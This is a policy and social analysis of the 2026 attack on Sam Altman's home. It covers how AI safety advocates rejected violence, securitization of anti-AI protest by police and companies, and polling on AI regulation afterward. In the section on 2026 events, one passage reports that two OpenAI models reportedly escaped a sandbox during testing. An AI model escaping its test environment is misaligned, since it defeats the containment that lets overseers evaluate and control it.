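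He would keep probability estimates and conditional claims, including "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares. He says this sentence describes cause and effect, while calling someone a "mass murderer" assigns guilt.

The distinction is useful but doesn't remove the risk, because a reader who knows that OpenAI is trying to build superintelligence can work out who the title applies to. Krishnan called the attack the logical outcome of that title. However, advocates have to say that building superintelligence would be deadly in order to give their warning, but they don't have to call anyone evil. Ball also complains that the advocates sound too certain, and they could easily improve on this by saying how likely they think extinction is.

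Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, went further and proposed closing the volunteer groups. According to The AI Daily Brief, he argued that activism by non-experts now adds little, because experts are already giving the warning, and that it risks violent outbreaks. But RealClearMarkets reports that Moreno-Gama became a "crusader" after reading critics such as Yudkowsky. Those writings would still have been online if the groups had closed.

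### Would a consistent believer use violence?

Advocates have given Schachtel's question two answers. Mowshowitz holds that violence is wrong and would be wrong "even if it were effective". Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about why it wouldn't be effective:

1. A superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so only a worldwide halt would prevent extinction.
2. No single person or company is essential. If a chief executive disappears, the board appoints another, and if a company collapses, its rivals buy the chips it would have used.
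3. An attack therefore delays superintelligence very little, if at all.
4. A worldwide halt needs public and government support, which attacks reduce.

Other advocates explained how violence hurts their cause. The AI researcher David Krueger wrote that terrorism would help critics discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Soares pointed out that once people kill for a cause, politicians who support it feel like cowards giving in to terrorists.

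The fourth step is the least certain. A reader's comment below Yudkowsky's essay cites Orazani and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments. Peaceful protest increased support for the protesters' cause, with an effect size of 0.25, while violent protest had an effect of −0.04, which can't be distinguished from zero. So the experiments are stronger evidence that violence fails to win people over than that it drives them away.

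Suppose attacks do harm the cause slightly. Invented numbers show why high stakes don't then justify them. Say the risk of extinction is 50% without a treaty and 10% with one, and peaceful campaigning has a 5% chance of achieving the treaty. An attack cuts that chance to 4%:

- Risk without the attack: 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 10% = 48%
- Risk with the attack: 0.96 × 50% + 0.04 × 10% = 48.4%

In a world of eight billion people, the extra 0.4 points amount to 32 million expected deaths. To do any good, the attack would have to lower the risk by more than 0.4 points in some other way, such as by delaying a company. Schachtel is right that higher stakes increase the benefit of an act that lowers the risk, but they increase the harm of an act that raises it just as much. A believer who judges acts only by their results therefore has to ask whether an attack would raise or lower the risk.

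A frightened person may get that estimate wrong, which is the best argument for also having a rule against violence. People are bad at judging when killing would do good, particularly when they see themselves as humanity's last defence, so they do better to rule it out in advance. Yudkowsky made this argument years before the attack. Force in defence of others is also usually permitted only if it is necessary and has a reasonable chance of preventing the harm. Attacking Altman met neither condition, because lawful ways to oppose OpenAI remained open and the company would have carried on without him.

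A consistent believer can reject violence both on principle and because of its consequences. Advocates should give both reasons, because they are speaking to different audiences. One accuser complained that advocates condemned violence mainly as ineffective, which isn't the same as not wanting it. Mowshowitz replies that people stress ineffectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral. Stressing it makes sense when trying to dissuade a potential attacker who has convinced himself that ordinary morality doesn't apply, but the general public expects horror and may find the argument calculating.

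Accusers also say that Yudkowsky already supports violence, because he wants states to enforce a ban, with airstrikes on illegal data centers as a last resort. He answers that lawful force is predictable and avoidable. Under a ban, Altman could stay safe by obeying a published rule, but there is no rule he can obey to stay safe from strangers with firebombs. One reader asked Yudkowsky what should happen if governments refuse to act. The distinction between lawful and unlawful force isn't enough to settle that question, so he has to rely on his other arguments.

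### Who else used such language, and who applauded

Altman responded on the day of the attack with a blog post that included a photograph of his family. He called fear of AI "justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also suggested that an "incendiary" article about him, apparently a long investigation in *The New Yorker*, had put him in more danger. He later said he regretted using the word "incendiary".

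In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Casey Newton replies that AI executives inflamed the debate themselves. Newton, whose fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, quotes a 2015 post in which Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Even RealClearMarkets, which published an attack on "AI doom rhetoric", reports that Moreno-Gama's writings quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including his estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

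This reply shows that it is unfair to blame only the activists for frightening people, but their language could still have contributed to the attack, as could the executives'. The executives' warnings also don't include the accusations of murder that Ball complained about.

Newton's stronger point is that Altman advises working through the democratic process, but OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill, which the governor then vetoed, and lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. Wright similarly suspects that Moreno-Gama may have been driven as much by seeing rich people block regulation as by Yudkowsky's arguments. Wright more or less admits that this is a guess about Moreno-Gama's motives, but the accusation against Yudkowsky also rests on such a guess.

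Much of the applause for the attack seems to have come from people outside the safety movement. The AI Daily Brief found an Instagram comment that read "I hope that Molotov is okay", with 4,631 likes, and another asking how to contribute to bail, with 3,357. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a generational divide, which fits earlier polling on the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. Mowshowitz is sure that the Instagram users who applauded had reasons unrelated to extinction. He is probably right about most of them, although nobody asked them for their reasons. The comments suggest that safety advocates didn't create the public's tolerance for attacks on executives, but don't explain why Moreno-Gama, who did write about extinction, went to Altman's home.

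### An experiment on distancing

Observers may judge moderates by what radicals do, so it matters how moderates respond. *They're going too far* tested this with 1,407 Austrian adults who weren't activists. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and adapted the climate descriptions that Simpson and colleagues had used in the United States.

Each participant read about two invented climate groups. One, KlimaJetzt, used either moderate or radical tactics. The other, KlimaAlarm, was always moderate and either endorsed KlimaJetzt's actions or distanced itself from them. That gives four combinations:

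| Average rating of KlimaAlarm | KlimaJetzt moderate, endorsed | KlimaJetzt moderate, rejected | KlimaJetzt radical, endorsed | KlimaJetzt radical, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 3.84 | 3.72 | 3.96 | 4.60 |
| Willingness to act for it | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| Warmth of its members | 4.43 | 4.05 | 4.61 | 5.16 |

When KlimaAlarm distanced itself from the other group, participants supported it more if that group was radical than if it was moderate, with an effect size of 0.48. When KlimaAlarm endorsed the other group, the effect was 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. Participants also saw KlimaAlarm as less radical and identified with it more when it rejected the radicals, as the contrast explanation predicts.

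When the other group was peaceful, participants rated KlimaAlarm's members as less warm if KlimaAlarm distanced itself from that group (4.05 compared with 4.43), perhaps because criticising a harmless ally looks disloyal. Safety advocates who disown lawful protesters to seem respectable might therefore lose some goodwill.

KlimaAlarm never stayed silent in the experiment, so the results show that rejecting radicals works better than endorsing them, but not that it works better than ignoring them. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, the moderates said nothing about the radicals and still gained a little support. Silence may be harmless when nobody connects the two groups, but in April 2026 many people were connecting them.

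The result may also be too optimistic for a case like the attack on Altman. The experiment was about radical climate protest, such as vandalism, not attempted murder. The review that the University of Hamburg summarises links violence to harm for moderates. In the experiment, no critics told participants that KlimaAlarm's rejection was insincere. The sample was also meant to be representative, but it included only 96 of the 176 women over 65 the researchers wanted.

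News coverage may also affect audiences differently. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* covers 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments about the moderate group Fridays for Future and the more radical Last Generation. After short-term increases in coverage of Last Generation's protests, support for Fridays for Future rose in articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets but fell in comments at right-leaning ones, though neither pattern lasted. A safety group seeking to keep support from both parties could therefore gain with one audience and lose with the other.

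### What a credible rejection contains

No experiment has compared ways of wording a rejection of violence, so advice on the details rests on judgment. PauseAI's statement is a good model in most respects. It condemns the attack without conditions, wishes Altman and his family safety, and gives checkable facts about the suspect, including awkward ones such as the deletion of some of his messages. Disclosing such facts early makes it harder for an accuser to allege a cover-up later.

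The end of the statement is weaker. PauseAI argues that the alternative to organised, peaceful movements is desperate individuals acting alone. Mowshowitz thought this kind of talk risked inflaming the situation for little benefit, and a hostile reader could take it as a threat of more violence if PauseAI doesn't get its way. The claim may be true in general, because people who believe lawful politics works have less reason to turn to violence. But Moreno-Gama already had a peaceful group nearby, and it didn't stop him.

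A rejection of violence can also fail because the speaker hedges. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI told reporters that "violence will not help", but added that she hoped this would be the "icebreaking moment" that led everyone to listen to the public. She was calling for a conversation, but her remark makes the attack sound useful. Liron Shapira, another advocate, avoided this by saying there was "no silver lining".

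Repeating the accusation is a subtler mistake. PauseAI quoted the phrase "PauseAI activist" to deny it, but some readers may remember the phrase and forget the denial. Beginning with the facts of the suspect's involvement is usually safer. But a group can't entirely avoid addressing the accusation when journalists such as Goldman are already asking about it.

Staying silent would have left that coverage to the accusers. Silence makes more sense when an attack has no apparent link to a group. If PauseAI had rushed to condemn the shooting at the Indianapolis councilman's home, it might have led people to associate the group with the shooting, which few had done.

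Groups can also be associated with what their former leaders say. Mowshowitz criticised a statement about the attack by "StopAI's Guido Reichstadter", although Stop AI says it had removed Reichstadter the year before. Groups should therefore announce expulsions publicly when they happen.

### Chat servers and reports to the police

Stop AI's moderators, like PauseAI's, enforced their rules on Moreno-Gama. He asked on Stop AI's server whether he could discuss violence against AI founders, according to Dawn. The moderators told him he would be banned for it, and he never came back.

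The rules kept calls for violence off the servers but didn't reveal what he was planning. A ban protects other members and the group's reputation, but it may send a dangerous person somewhere where nobody will argue with him. Asking permission to discuss violence is itself a warning sign, and a moderator who sees such a request could save the message, talk to the person privately and tell someone responsible for safety. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that recruits people to work on AI risk, argued after the attack that preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

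Groups can't report everyone who sounds desperate. If a server had 10,000 members, one of them dangerous, and moderators wrongly suspected only 1% of the harmless ones, they would send police about 100 false reports, and frightened members would learn to keep quiet. A person's conduct is a better basis for judgment than how likely they think extinction is. A named target, a date for an attack, an attempt to get a weapon or an assault on a colleague is a good reason to call the police at once.

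Sam Kirchner's behavior in November 2025 passed that threshold. He allegedly assaulted a colleague, and RealClearMarkets reports that he said "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me" and that callers told police he had threatened to buy powerful weapons and kill OpenAI employees. Stop AI alerted the police, and Krueger phoned AI companies to warn their security teams. These calls are much better evidence of sincerity than a public statement, because they protect the possible victims and can embarrass the movement. Weiss-Blatt now cites the lockdown that followed at OpenAI as one of the warning signs about the people "fueling AI panic".

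## How governments and companies treat AI opposition as a security threat

Stop AI's members called the police about one man whose conduct had alarmed them. Police and companies can also monitor people because of their opinions. Political scientists call it securitization when officials treat a political dispute as a security threat and leave it to police and intelligence agencies.

A few violent acts can affect lawful groups this way in three steps:

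1. Analysts give a new kind of threat a name, usually after an attack or a run of alarming posts.
2. Other agencies start collecting information under that name. Since attackers are very rare, most of the information is about people who have done nothing violent.
3. People who hear about this see a new risk in joining a lawful group or attending its meetings.

A nurse on a work visa who wants to complain about a data center at a town hall might stay home if she believes that police keep notes on who speaks, even though speaking is legal and nobody has threatened her. In the United States, residents have complained about data centers at public meetings, and police have kept notes on speakers. It is plausible that this keeps some people from speaking, but nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI.

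### A new category of extremist

In May 2026, WIRED reported on more than 1,000 unpublished pages from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*, these agencies have written a growing number of reports that appear to link hostility to AI with possible domestic terrorism. The New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau used the term "anti-tech violent extremism", which doesn't appear in any public DHS or FBI report on domestic extremism.

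The agencies discuss very different people under this heading. The New York bureau drew attention to the arrest and trial of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of the Zizians, whom investigators have linked to several killings. Several fusion centers followed town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centers.

The bureau also predicted that, within five years, upheaval from AI may lead to big protests that turn into riots and extremist violence. The word "may" makes this prediction hard to disprove, and the prediction makes lawful protest look like an early stage of violence. The attack on Altman's home did not grow out of a protest. PauseAI says the man accused of it had attended none of its events, so officers would not have found him by watching the group's marches, and his online remark about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" was a much better clue.

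Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* describes a Virginia bulletin about anti-government extremists who might scout technology sites before an attack. Critics described problems with the documents, whose lists of suspicious behavior include taking photographs, observing security arrangements and attending demonstrations. Both a saboteur and a resident preparing slides for a zoning hearing might photograph the fence around a substation, and there are far more residents than saboteurs. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, called reports of suspicious activity "incredibly unreliable" and said they let officers "see what they want to see in the facts".

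The FBI replied that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and federal crimes, or who threaten national security, and had no further comment. That answer covers the FBI's own investigations but doesn't explain why fusion centers were tracking budget meetings.

Agencies have difficulty identifying people who might attack a data center. The Counter Extremism Project explains that counterterrorism systems mostly look for known organizations, financial networks and clear ideologies, but an attacker may be an angry neighbor with none of these. Analysts then have little to go on except people's opinions.

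A loose category can also include crimes that have little to do with technology, which makes the threat to AI appear to be growing quickly. In June 2026 the FBI said it had stopped a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones. The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) reports that the Justice Department considers opposition to AI data centers one of the motives. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, describes a weaker connection. An affidavit alleges that one suspect had been in contact with an "ultra-religious and anti-government" group, whose grievances included the water that data centers use.

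### The Philadelphia bulletin

*Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) made public a bulletin from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department. The center judged that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centers, and it treated "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of the risk. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, so by its own description the center was counting protected conduct as a sign of danger.

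The bulletin's evidence was uneven. Some internet users had written about burning down data centers or visiting them with explosives, and police who read such posts should look into them. The center also cited a Facebook meme and references to the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. It admitted "a lack of specific information on plans" to attack data centers near Philadelphia, but it still sent the bulletin through the national network of fusion centers and named three planned facilities as possible targets of protest.

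The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026) dates the bulletin to December 4, 2025, and reports that the center had only "medium confidence" in its judgment. The bulletin came four months before the shooting in Indianapolis and the attack on Altman's home, so the April attacks didn't create the suspicion, although they probably made it easier to defend. Its forecast was partly right, since someone did turn violent over a data center, but the target was a councilman's house in another city.

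Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, said that such assessments provide awareness and are not meant "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". That may well be the intention, but an officer in another state who reads the bulletin without knowing about the local dispute may come to associate protest with extremism. The civil rights lawyer Paul Hetznecker called the bulletin an effort "to demonize community opposition" to data centers.

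In 2010 Pennsylvania Governor Ed Rendell apologised because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on advocacy groups, including opponents of fracking. Critics of Flock, a company whose cameras record license plates, now face similar monitoring. According to 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts*, police agencies are trying to link people who campaign against mass surveillance to people who destroy the cameras.

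### Federal orders and bills

Several federal measures from mid-2026 look like answers to the April attacks, but most had another purpose:

| Measure | Main purpose | Bearing on opponents of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act, May 8 | Security strategy for communities near data centers | None apparent |
| Executive order, June 2 | AI cybersecurity, a voluntary framework for advanced models, cybercrime | None apparent |
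| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2 | AI regulation | A report on data center security, among other subjects |
| Presidential memo, June | Faster use of AI by national security agencies | Protects data centers, but from foreign adversaries |
| Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act, June | Anti-drone weapons for owners of critical infrastructure | Follows warnings of domestic terrorism |

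Abrams mentions a recent order and a bipartisan House bill, probably the order of June 2 and the Great American AI Act, as signs that the government can respond constructively to public anger. She presents them as regulation of AI, not as measures against extremists, and their contents fit that description. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists only the three subjects that the table gives for the order. The cybersecurity part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would require a report on the security of data centers, open-source software and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

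Two other measures respond to dangers from abroad. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an instruction to guard models and data centers from foreign adversaries. *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (Office of Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, 2026) refers to attacks on data centers in Ukraine and the Middle East. Some of Subramanyam's constituents live within 100 feet of a data center, and his bill is meant to protect residents like them, who are the kind of people who oppose data centers.

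The anti-drone bill comes closest to being a response to domestic opponents. Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers* reports that the bill followed investors' warnings about terrorism against data centers. The bill would apply to assets that the secretary of Homeland Security classes as critical infrastructure, a status dams and hospitals already have.

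That status could matter more than the drones. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups have spent months lobbying for AI to receive the status, which would let AI companies and federal police exchange more information about US citizens. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that usually campaigns for AI regulation, argued in August that AI deserves its own category because so many critical sectors now depend on it. Boguslaw's unnamed sources predict that the status will be used mainly to surveil critics. They may be right, but there is also another reason to grant it, which is that banks and airlines are vulnerable to AI-related failures. The effect on protesters would depend on whether companies gave police records of attempted break-ins or the names of people protesting outside.

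President Trump's administration has also attacked opponents of AI without mentioning violence. In September, Raw Story's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (2026) reported that Trump was casting Americans who oppose AI and data centers as agents of China, and that a Justice Department warning had raised fears of prosecutions. Raw Story is a partisan outlet relaying someone else's report, and a warning may not lead to a conviction. Still, the accusation of working for China is more awkward for PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands and has chapters abroad, than for residents fighting a substation.

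The administration already had a broader policy it could apply. NSPM-7, a 2025 presidential memorandum, directed federal agencies to investigate political violence with a focus on groups tied to views such as "anti-capitalism", according to Gizmodo. Many complaints about who profits from AI could count as anti-capitalist.

### Guards, monitoring and the duty to protect staff

Some of the threats against AI company employees are serious. On April 15, 2026, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man got into Anthropic's San Francisco office and delivered an envelope for an executive. In what he presented as a warning, he said the executive was at risk of being killed. The episode ended without force or an arrest, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), an Italian article that draws on *The Wall Street Journal*. San Francisco police have since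 responded several times to threats against staff at AI companies. Some people applied for jobs, in some cases under false names, and then threatened employees. Receptionists and recruiters, who don't have bodyguards, meet such people before any executive does.

Nearly 40% of leading technology companies reported spending on executives' security in 2025, up from about 27% four years earlier. The killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024 probably explains some of the increase, which came before the attacks of April 2026.

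Il Post also cites Liferaft, a firm that monitors the internet for corporate clients, which found a sevenfold rise in threats against AI executives and data centers between late February and May 2026. Liferaft sells protection against such threats, and the period it measured includes the April attacks, when angry posts about Altman must have been unusually common. A sevenfold rise could also mean an increase from 10 threats to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000, which would call for very different precautions.

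Monitoring may affect lawful advocates, while guards at the door hardly do. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, September 10, 2026) reports on a project that would go beyond ordinary office security. Anthropic has good reason to search public posts for threats after what happened in April. It also has reason to know when a crowd will gather, as activists did outside Nasdaq's New York headquarters on November 19 to protest the company's stock market listing. It would have much less reason to keep records on people who have only criticised it.

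The important details of such a system include whether it searches for threats or for critics, how long the company keeps the results, and whether it gives them to police. The First Amendment restricts governments but not companies, so Anthropic could legally compile information on protesters that a police department might have to justify in court. An advocate who might later apply for a job at the company could also reasonably worry about what its security team had on file.

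### Whether suspicion adds to the danger

Two researchers who have drawn attention to anti-technology violence also warn against overreacting to it. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues that treating lawful opposition as a security threat may strengthen the belief that peaceful protest is useless, and so push some people toward violence, according to a summary by Counter Extremism Project. Lubrano discusses the dangers of "over-securitising legitimate concerns about technology". At an event in July, he said that people harmed by progress "have all the rights to be involved in shaping it", according to The National.

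Veilleux-Lepage told the same audience that technology executives too often treat regulation as a concession to extremists. He defended New York's pause on large data centers, arguing that publishing studies of their effects makes it easier to see who is responsible for what. He also partly blamed the executives' "AI evangelism", since people who keep hearing that AI will inevitably change everything may conclude that they have no say.

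The warning about lawful opposition is plausible but has little direct evidence. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had reportedly said that people must exhaust all peaceful means before considering violence. Someone who thinks that way might take a police file on a peaceful group as proof that those means had been exhausted. But his lawyers blame psychosis, and no public evidence suggests that surveillance influenced him.

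Harsh treatment may not win protesters public sympathy, since most people in the British poll on Just Stop Oil's jailed members approved of the sentences. The poll doesn't refute Veilleux-Lepage, because he is concerned about a handful of people who might turn violent, and a poll of average opinion would miss them. Safety advocates therefore can't count on police suspicion to bring them supporters, even if it makes an attack more likely.

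The Counter Extremism Project points out that dismissing all hostile posts as empty talk is also risky, and suggests that analysts look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement toward action. Abrams similarly wants intelligence work to focus on signs of violent intent. Residents who complain at a budget meeting show none of these signs. Sam Kirchner, who allegedly threatened to buy weapons and kill employees of a named company, showed at least two. The suspect in the attack on Altman's home is a harder case. His remark about technology executives named no particular person, so police using this test might have missed him until he drew up his list of names and addresses.

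Police also need help from the groups themselves, as they got from Stop AI in Kirchner's case. Members of a lawful group are the most likely to notice when a colleague turns dangerous, but they may hesitate to call the police if they believe the police are already watching all of them.

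## What has happened to safety advocates since April 2026

Safety advocates' warnings get far more attention now than before the attack on Sam Altman's home, and there is little sign that politicians or the public have turned against the advocates. This doesn't show the attack helped them, or even that it did no harm, because they might have gained more without it.

Legitimacy and policy influence need separate measures. Signs of legitimacy include polls, press coverage, membership, donations and invitations from officials. Bills, election spending and company commitments are signs of influence only if they would have been different without the advocates.

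### Public support for regulation

No pollster seems to ask regularly about PauseAI, ControlAI or any other safety group by name. Questions about AI regulation are the nearest substitute, but a rough one. A voter can want strict rules and still have a low opinion of PauseAI, and support for regulation isn't specific to safety groups, since unions and bishops want it too.

The best before-and-after measure comes from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed nearly the same people in February and March and again in June and July. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65.4% to 67.9%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The attack doesn't seem to have drawn many people to the subject either. The share who had heard at least a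 moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first survey and 76% in the second.

Other repeated questions also show modest rises, some from before the attack. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether people wanted more regulation. Pew Research Center (2026) repeated its yearly question about concern and excitement.

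| Poll and answer | Earlier result | Later result | Was the attack in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll: government isn't doing enough | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) | No |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | Yes |
| Navigator Research: want more regulation | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) | Yes |
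| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | Yes |

Quinnipiac's figure rose by about 0.4 points a month before the attack. At that pace, it would have risen by 1.7 points in the four months between Annenberg's surveys, close to the 2.5 points Annenberg found. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think the attack changed the trend. Fear of extinction was also growing before the attack, with YouGov (2025) finding that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race had risen since March of that year.

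Comparing different polls is riskier. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63%. In September, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 64%. But 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while almost everyone in the September poll gave a definite answer. Among people with a definite opinion, the share who found AI too fast was 75% in February and about 66% in September. The two polls could therefore support a claim of either no change or a sharp fall. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), also from September, reported a third poll in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

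Many other polls, which asked their questions only once, show that majorities supported regulation both before and after the attack. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a poll that ended three days before the attack, in which a majority favored stricter rules even if America lost its lead. In May, 77% of voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Just before the November elections, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reported that distrust of large technology companies crossed party lines.

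AI did quickly become more important to people relative to other issues. Navigator Research asks Americans to choose five priorities for the president and Congress. AI was on 7% of lists in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Ten points of that 14-point rise came after August, at least four months after the attack. If the attack had been the main cause, most of the rise should have come in the spring.

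Even so, few people treat AI as their main concern. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll from around the start of June in which 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Many people can therefore believe a safety group's warning while few will vote on the issue.

### Press coverage, membership and access

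In the first days after the attack, journalists wrote about safety groups mainly in connection with the crime. Headlines described groups "facing questions" and the "dark underbelly" of a movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. She was criticising the language used in the debate, not calling for anyone to be excluded from it.

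People inside OpenAI disagreed about how to treat critics. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some criticism was irresponsible and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at the company, then wrote that it was "bad for the public discourse to lump all AI critics together". Duffy reports that Wolfe softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks. Still, within a week of an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Wolfe had publicly defended critics' right to express their concerns.

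The press also kept reporting on the groups' ordinary work. Nine days after the attack, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how ControlAI pays YouTube creators to spread its message. The videos on ControlAI's own channel drew only about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration in 2025 drew 1.6 million. ControlAI had found a way to reach a much larger audience before the attack, so the attack isn't needed to explain its later growth.

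By September, some coverage had a very different tone. In April, *Fortune* had introduced PauseAI and Stop AI as groups under suspicion. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), also in *Fortune*, treats the possibility of extinction as a subject that senators now discuss openly, and doesn't mention the April attack. Two articles by different writers aren't a trend, though. Measuring one would mean counting articles over many months and separating those that quote a safety group about policy from those that quote it about violence. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

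No public figures for membership or donations allow a before-and-after comparison either. A total such as PauseAI US's 194 meetings with lawmakers can't show a change unless the group splits it by month. The evidence on access is mostly individual examples. In October the Future of Life Institute helped organise a meeting between Pope Leo XIV and AI researchers, so the attack hadn't stopped the Vatican from working with it. But PauseAI may have been treated differently, because the suspect had used its chat server.

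### The main events of 2026

Five events after the attack seem to show advocates gaining legitimacy or influence. There is no sign that the people behind any of them cited the violence.

| Date | Event | Possible gain | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive order on early government access to advanced models | Influence | Concern about hacking by stronger models |
| July | Letter from AI company staff on slowing development | Legitimacy | Reported escape of two models from a test environment |
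| September | Resignation of Jacob Coxon from Anthropic | Legitimacy | Support from colleagues and a receptive public |
| October 8 | Yoshua Bengio's appeal to staff at AI companies | Legitimacy | Recent departures |
| November 30 | Proposal by Altman and Greg Brockman for agreed limits | Influence | Stronger models and pressure from staff |

The June order comes closer than any other federal policy to what safety advocates had wanted. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. But cybersecurity and cybercrime are among the order's main subjects, and an official could support early access out of concern about foreign hackers, without any influence from groups like PauseAI. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's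 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, which gave the signatories an obvious reason to write then.

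Coxon's resignation in September drew the most attention. His post accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and received more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg points out that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. This time, several of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly backed his account. Senator Ted Cruz, who had argued that regulation would make America lose its lead over China, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Such remarks give the safety strand legitimacy, but Cruz's would be evidence of influence only if the advocates changed how he voted.

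The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) a month after Coxon resigned. His appeal challenges the strategy of advocates who try to improve AI companies from inside. It could reduce their influence there, even if it made the movement more credible to outsiders.

The November proposal is the most likely of these events to have been a response to the attack, because Altman had been the target. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They said their concern was human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, who had signed the July letter, suggested the measure for the limits, so pressure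 from inside the company is a simpler explanation than fear of another firebomb.

The proposal also contrasts with OpenAI's position in the spring, when, according to The New Republic, it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded it from liability for large-scale harms caused by its models. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI gives up little by agreeing to limits in principle until other companies accept them and someone can check whether the companies comply.

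Election spending is no better evidence of an effect. AI investors and executives launched their network of political funds eight months before the attack. In the September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, according to Labow. Both parties therefore had votes to gain by taking the subject seriously in an election year, whether or not anyone had attacked Altman.

### Why a simple before-and-after comparison fails

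In February 2026, before the attack, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, warning that "the world is in peril". His post drew about a million views in 48 hours. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 times as many within days. Someone who compared only these two resignations might conclude that the attack had made the public ready to listen.

In a third resignation, Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Attention to such warnings therefore varied several-fold even between two resignations before the attack. Lichtenberg also describes research on cascades, in which people adopt a belief partly because they keep seeing others express it. A cascade can begin because an influential account happens to share a post early, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

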